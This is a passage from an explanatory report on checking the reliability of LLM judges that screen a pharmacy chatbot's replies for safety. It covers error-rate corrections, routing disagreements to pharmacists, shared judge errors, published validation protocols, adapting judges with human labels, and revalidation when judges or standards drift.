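The pharmacy can reuse the correction, which is an advantage over prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased if the labelled replies differ from the rest, for example because they came from an earlier month. The correction remains valid even if unsafe replies become more common, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's results show that these can differ greatly between models, so labelling a fresh random sample of each chatbot's replies is safer when the pharmacy has the resources.

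Both methods estimate a rate and leave the individual verdicts unchanged. They also treat the human labels as correct, so if the pharmacists consistently miss one kind of mistake, the estimate will leave it out too.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

If the pharmacy wants to find the unsafe replies as well as count them, it can accept the judge's clear verdicts and send the doubtful cases to a pharmacist. It could, for example, use two judges and send the pharmacist every reply on which they disagree.

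Suppose each of two judges is wrong on 100 of 1,000 replies. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 180 replies and both be wrong on about 10. If they share about two-thirds of their errors, as the judges in *CulturalRiddles* did, they will disagree on only about 66 and both be wrong on about 67. The pharmacists would then have fewer disagreements to review, but they would never see most of each judge's errors.

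Using judges from different companies should help catch errors that one judge misses. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, found that Anthropic's models in particular make very similar judgments, so a second Anthropic judge may add little. But judges from different companies may still all pass the same dangerous reply if they were trained before the drug interaction that makes it dangerous was discovered.

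The pharmacy can also send a judge's low-confidence verdicts for human review. It would have the judge give a confidence score with each verdict, then use human labels to choose a cutoff above which the judge agrees with pharmacists often enough, say 95% of the time. This controls the average rate of agreement on similar replies, but a verdict above the cutoff can still be wrong. Consistency across repeated runs of the same judge is a poor measure of confidence, since MagicSchool's judges often raised the same false alarm on every run.

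Voting has a similar weakness if the judges err in the same direction. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a panel of 14 judges that were too willing to approve outputs. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%, and a correction based on about 200 hours of human labelling to 1.2%. The four-judge rule works by making a lenient panel stricter, so it would probably increase the errors of a panel that was already too strict.

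People have to check a random sample of the replies on which the judges agreed to find shared errors. In the example with 67 shared errors, a pharmacist who checked 200 of these replies would expect to find about 14 mistaken verdicts. If the pharmacist found none, the error rate among agreed verdicts would probably be below 1.5%. The pharmacist should assess each reply before seeing the judges' verdicts, since annotators who saw the Universal Verifier's explanations changed about 17% of their outcome labels.

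Escalated cases are a poor sample for estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because the pharmacy selected them for being difficult.

### Validation protocols

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for anyone about to use a model judge. It has much in common with the auditing guidance that Google published in October 2026, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

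| Check | Norman and colleagues | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | at least three, with randomness at its minimum | several, to see how much the scores vary |
| Agreement with people | kappa or alpha, on at least two public benchmarks | a chance-corrected measure, against expert decisions |
| Position bias | swap the answers and report the bias | warns of it |
| Several judges | not required | at least two models, and a separate judge for each criterion |

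Norman and colleagues recommend checking that a judge's position bias is below 10 percentage points if its agreement with itself is above 0.95. They also recommend that the benchmarks cover both preferences and correctness.

These are sensible minimum checks, but a judge could pass them all and still be unsuitable for the pharmacy, because public benchmarks contain few replies like the pharmacy's. Google's comparison with experts is closer to what the pharmacy needs, provided the experts label the pharmacy's own replies. Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice when evaluation quality drops, without immediate human review. This can reveal that one judge has changed, but not that both make the same mistakes. Neither set of checks, as described, requires separate rates for false passes and false fails, which the pharmacy needs to correct its totals.

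People's labels can also help improve a judge that fails validation. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) adapted four small open models to score a shopping chatbot's replies for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They left each model unchanged and trained only 32 vectors, which are lists of numbers that go in front of the prompt and act like extra words. The training data were 9,615 replies with average scores from three people.

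The adapted judges agreed with people more closely than the originals did in all 12 combinations of model and property. The best of them, based on Qwen 3.5 9B, also beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three properties. But the two GPT models received only a short rubric and no training examples, so the comparison favours the adapted judge.

Some of the original judges' failures had simple causes. Llama 3.1 8B had partly applied the toxicity scale backwards, and reversing its scores raised its agreement from −0.54 to 0.39. Giving Qwen 3.5 9B the human annotators' full guidelines raised its agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training. The longer guidelines had mixed effects on bias and personalisation, but they take little effort to try before collecting thousands of labels.

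Adaptation also makes a judge more dependent on the people who supplied the labels. Janusko and colleagues trained their judge on rounded average scores, so it would learn any mistake that most annotators made and little about minority views. The adapted toxicity judges also improved on a second dataset, but their agreement with people on that dataset varied widely between models. Validating an adapted judge therefore requires new human labels that were not used to train it.

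### When to validate again

A validation result applies to one judge, one set of instructions and one kind of output. The pharmacy should repeat the validation whenever it replaces the judge or rewrites the rubric. It should also do so when it changes its chatbot, because the same judge can have different error rates on different models. Janusko and colleagues add that users' expectations and annotation guidelines change over time, so even an unchanged judge can stop matching the current standard. For the pharmacy, new medical evidence could make last year's labels wrong.

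The judge may also change, because companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, as Norman and colleagues point out. Their own results cover only five weeks in 2026. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that results from the same judge-based test could shift by 10% to 15% from one day to the next.

The pharmacy can detect changes in the judge by regularly running it on a fixed set of labelled replies. If the verdicts shift by more than they usually vary between runs, the judge has changed. But the fixed set will not contain new drugs or new kinds of question, so the pharmacists also need to label a fresh random sample from time to time. If the judge's verdicts on the fixed set are stable but it agrees with the pharmacists less often on fresh replies, the replies or the pharmacists' standards have probably changed.
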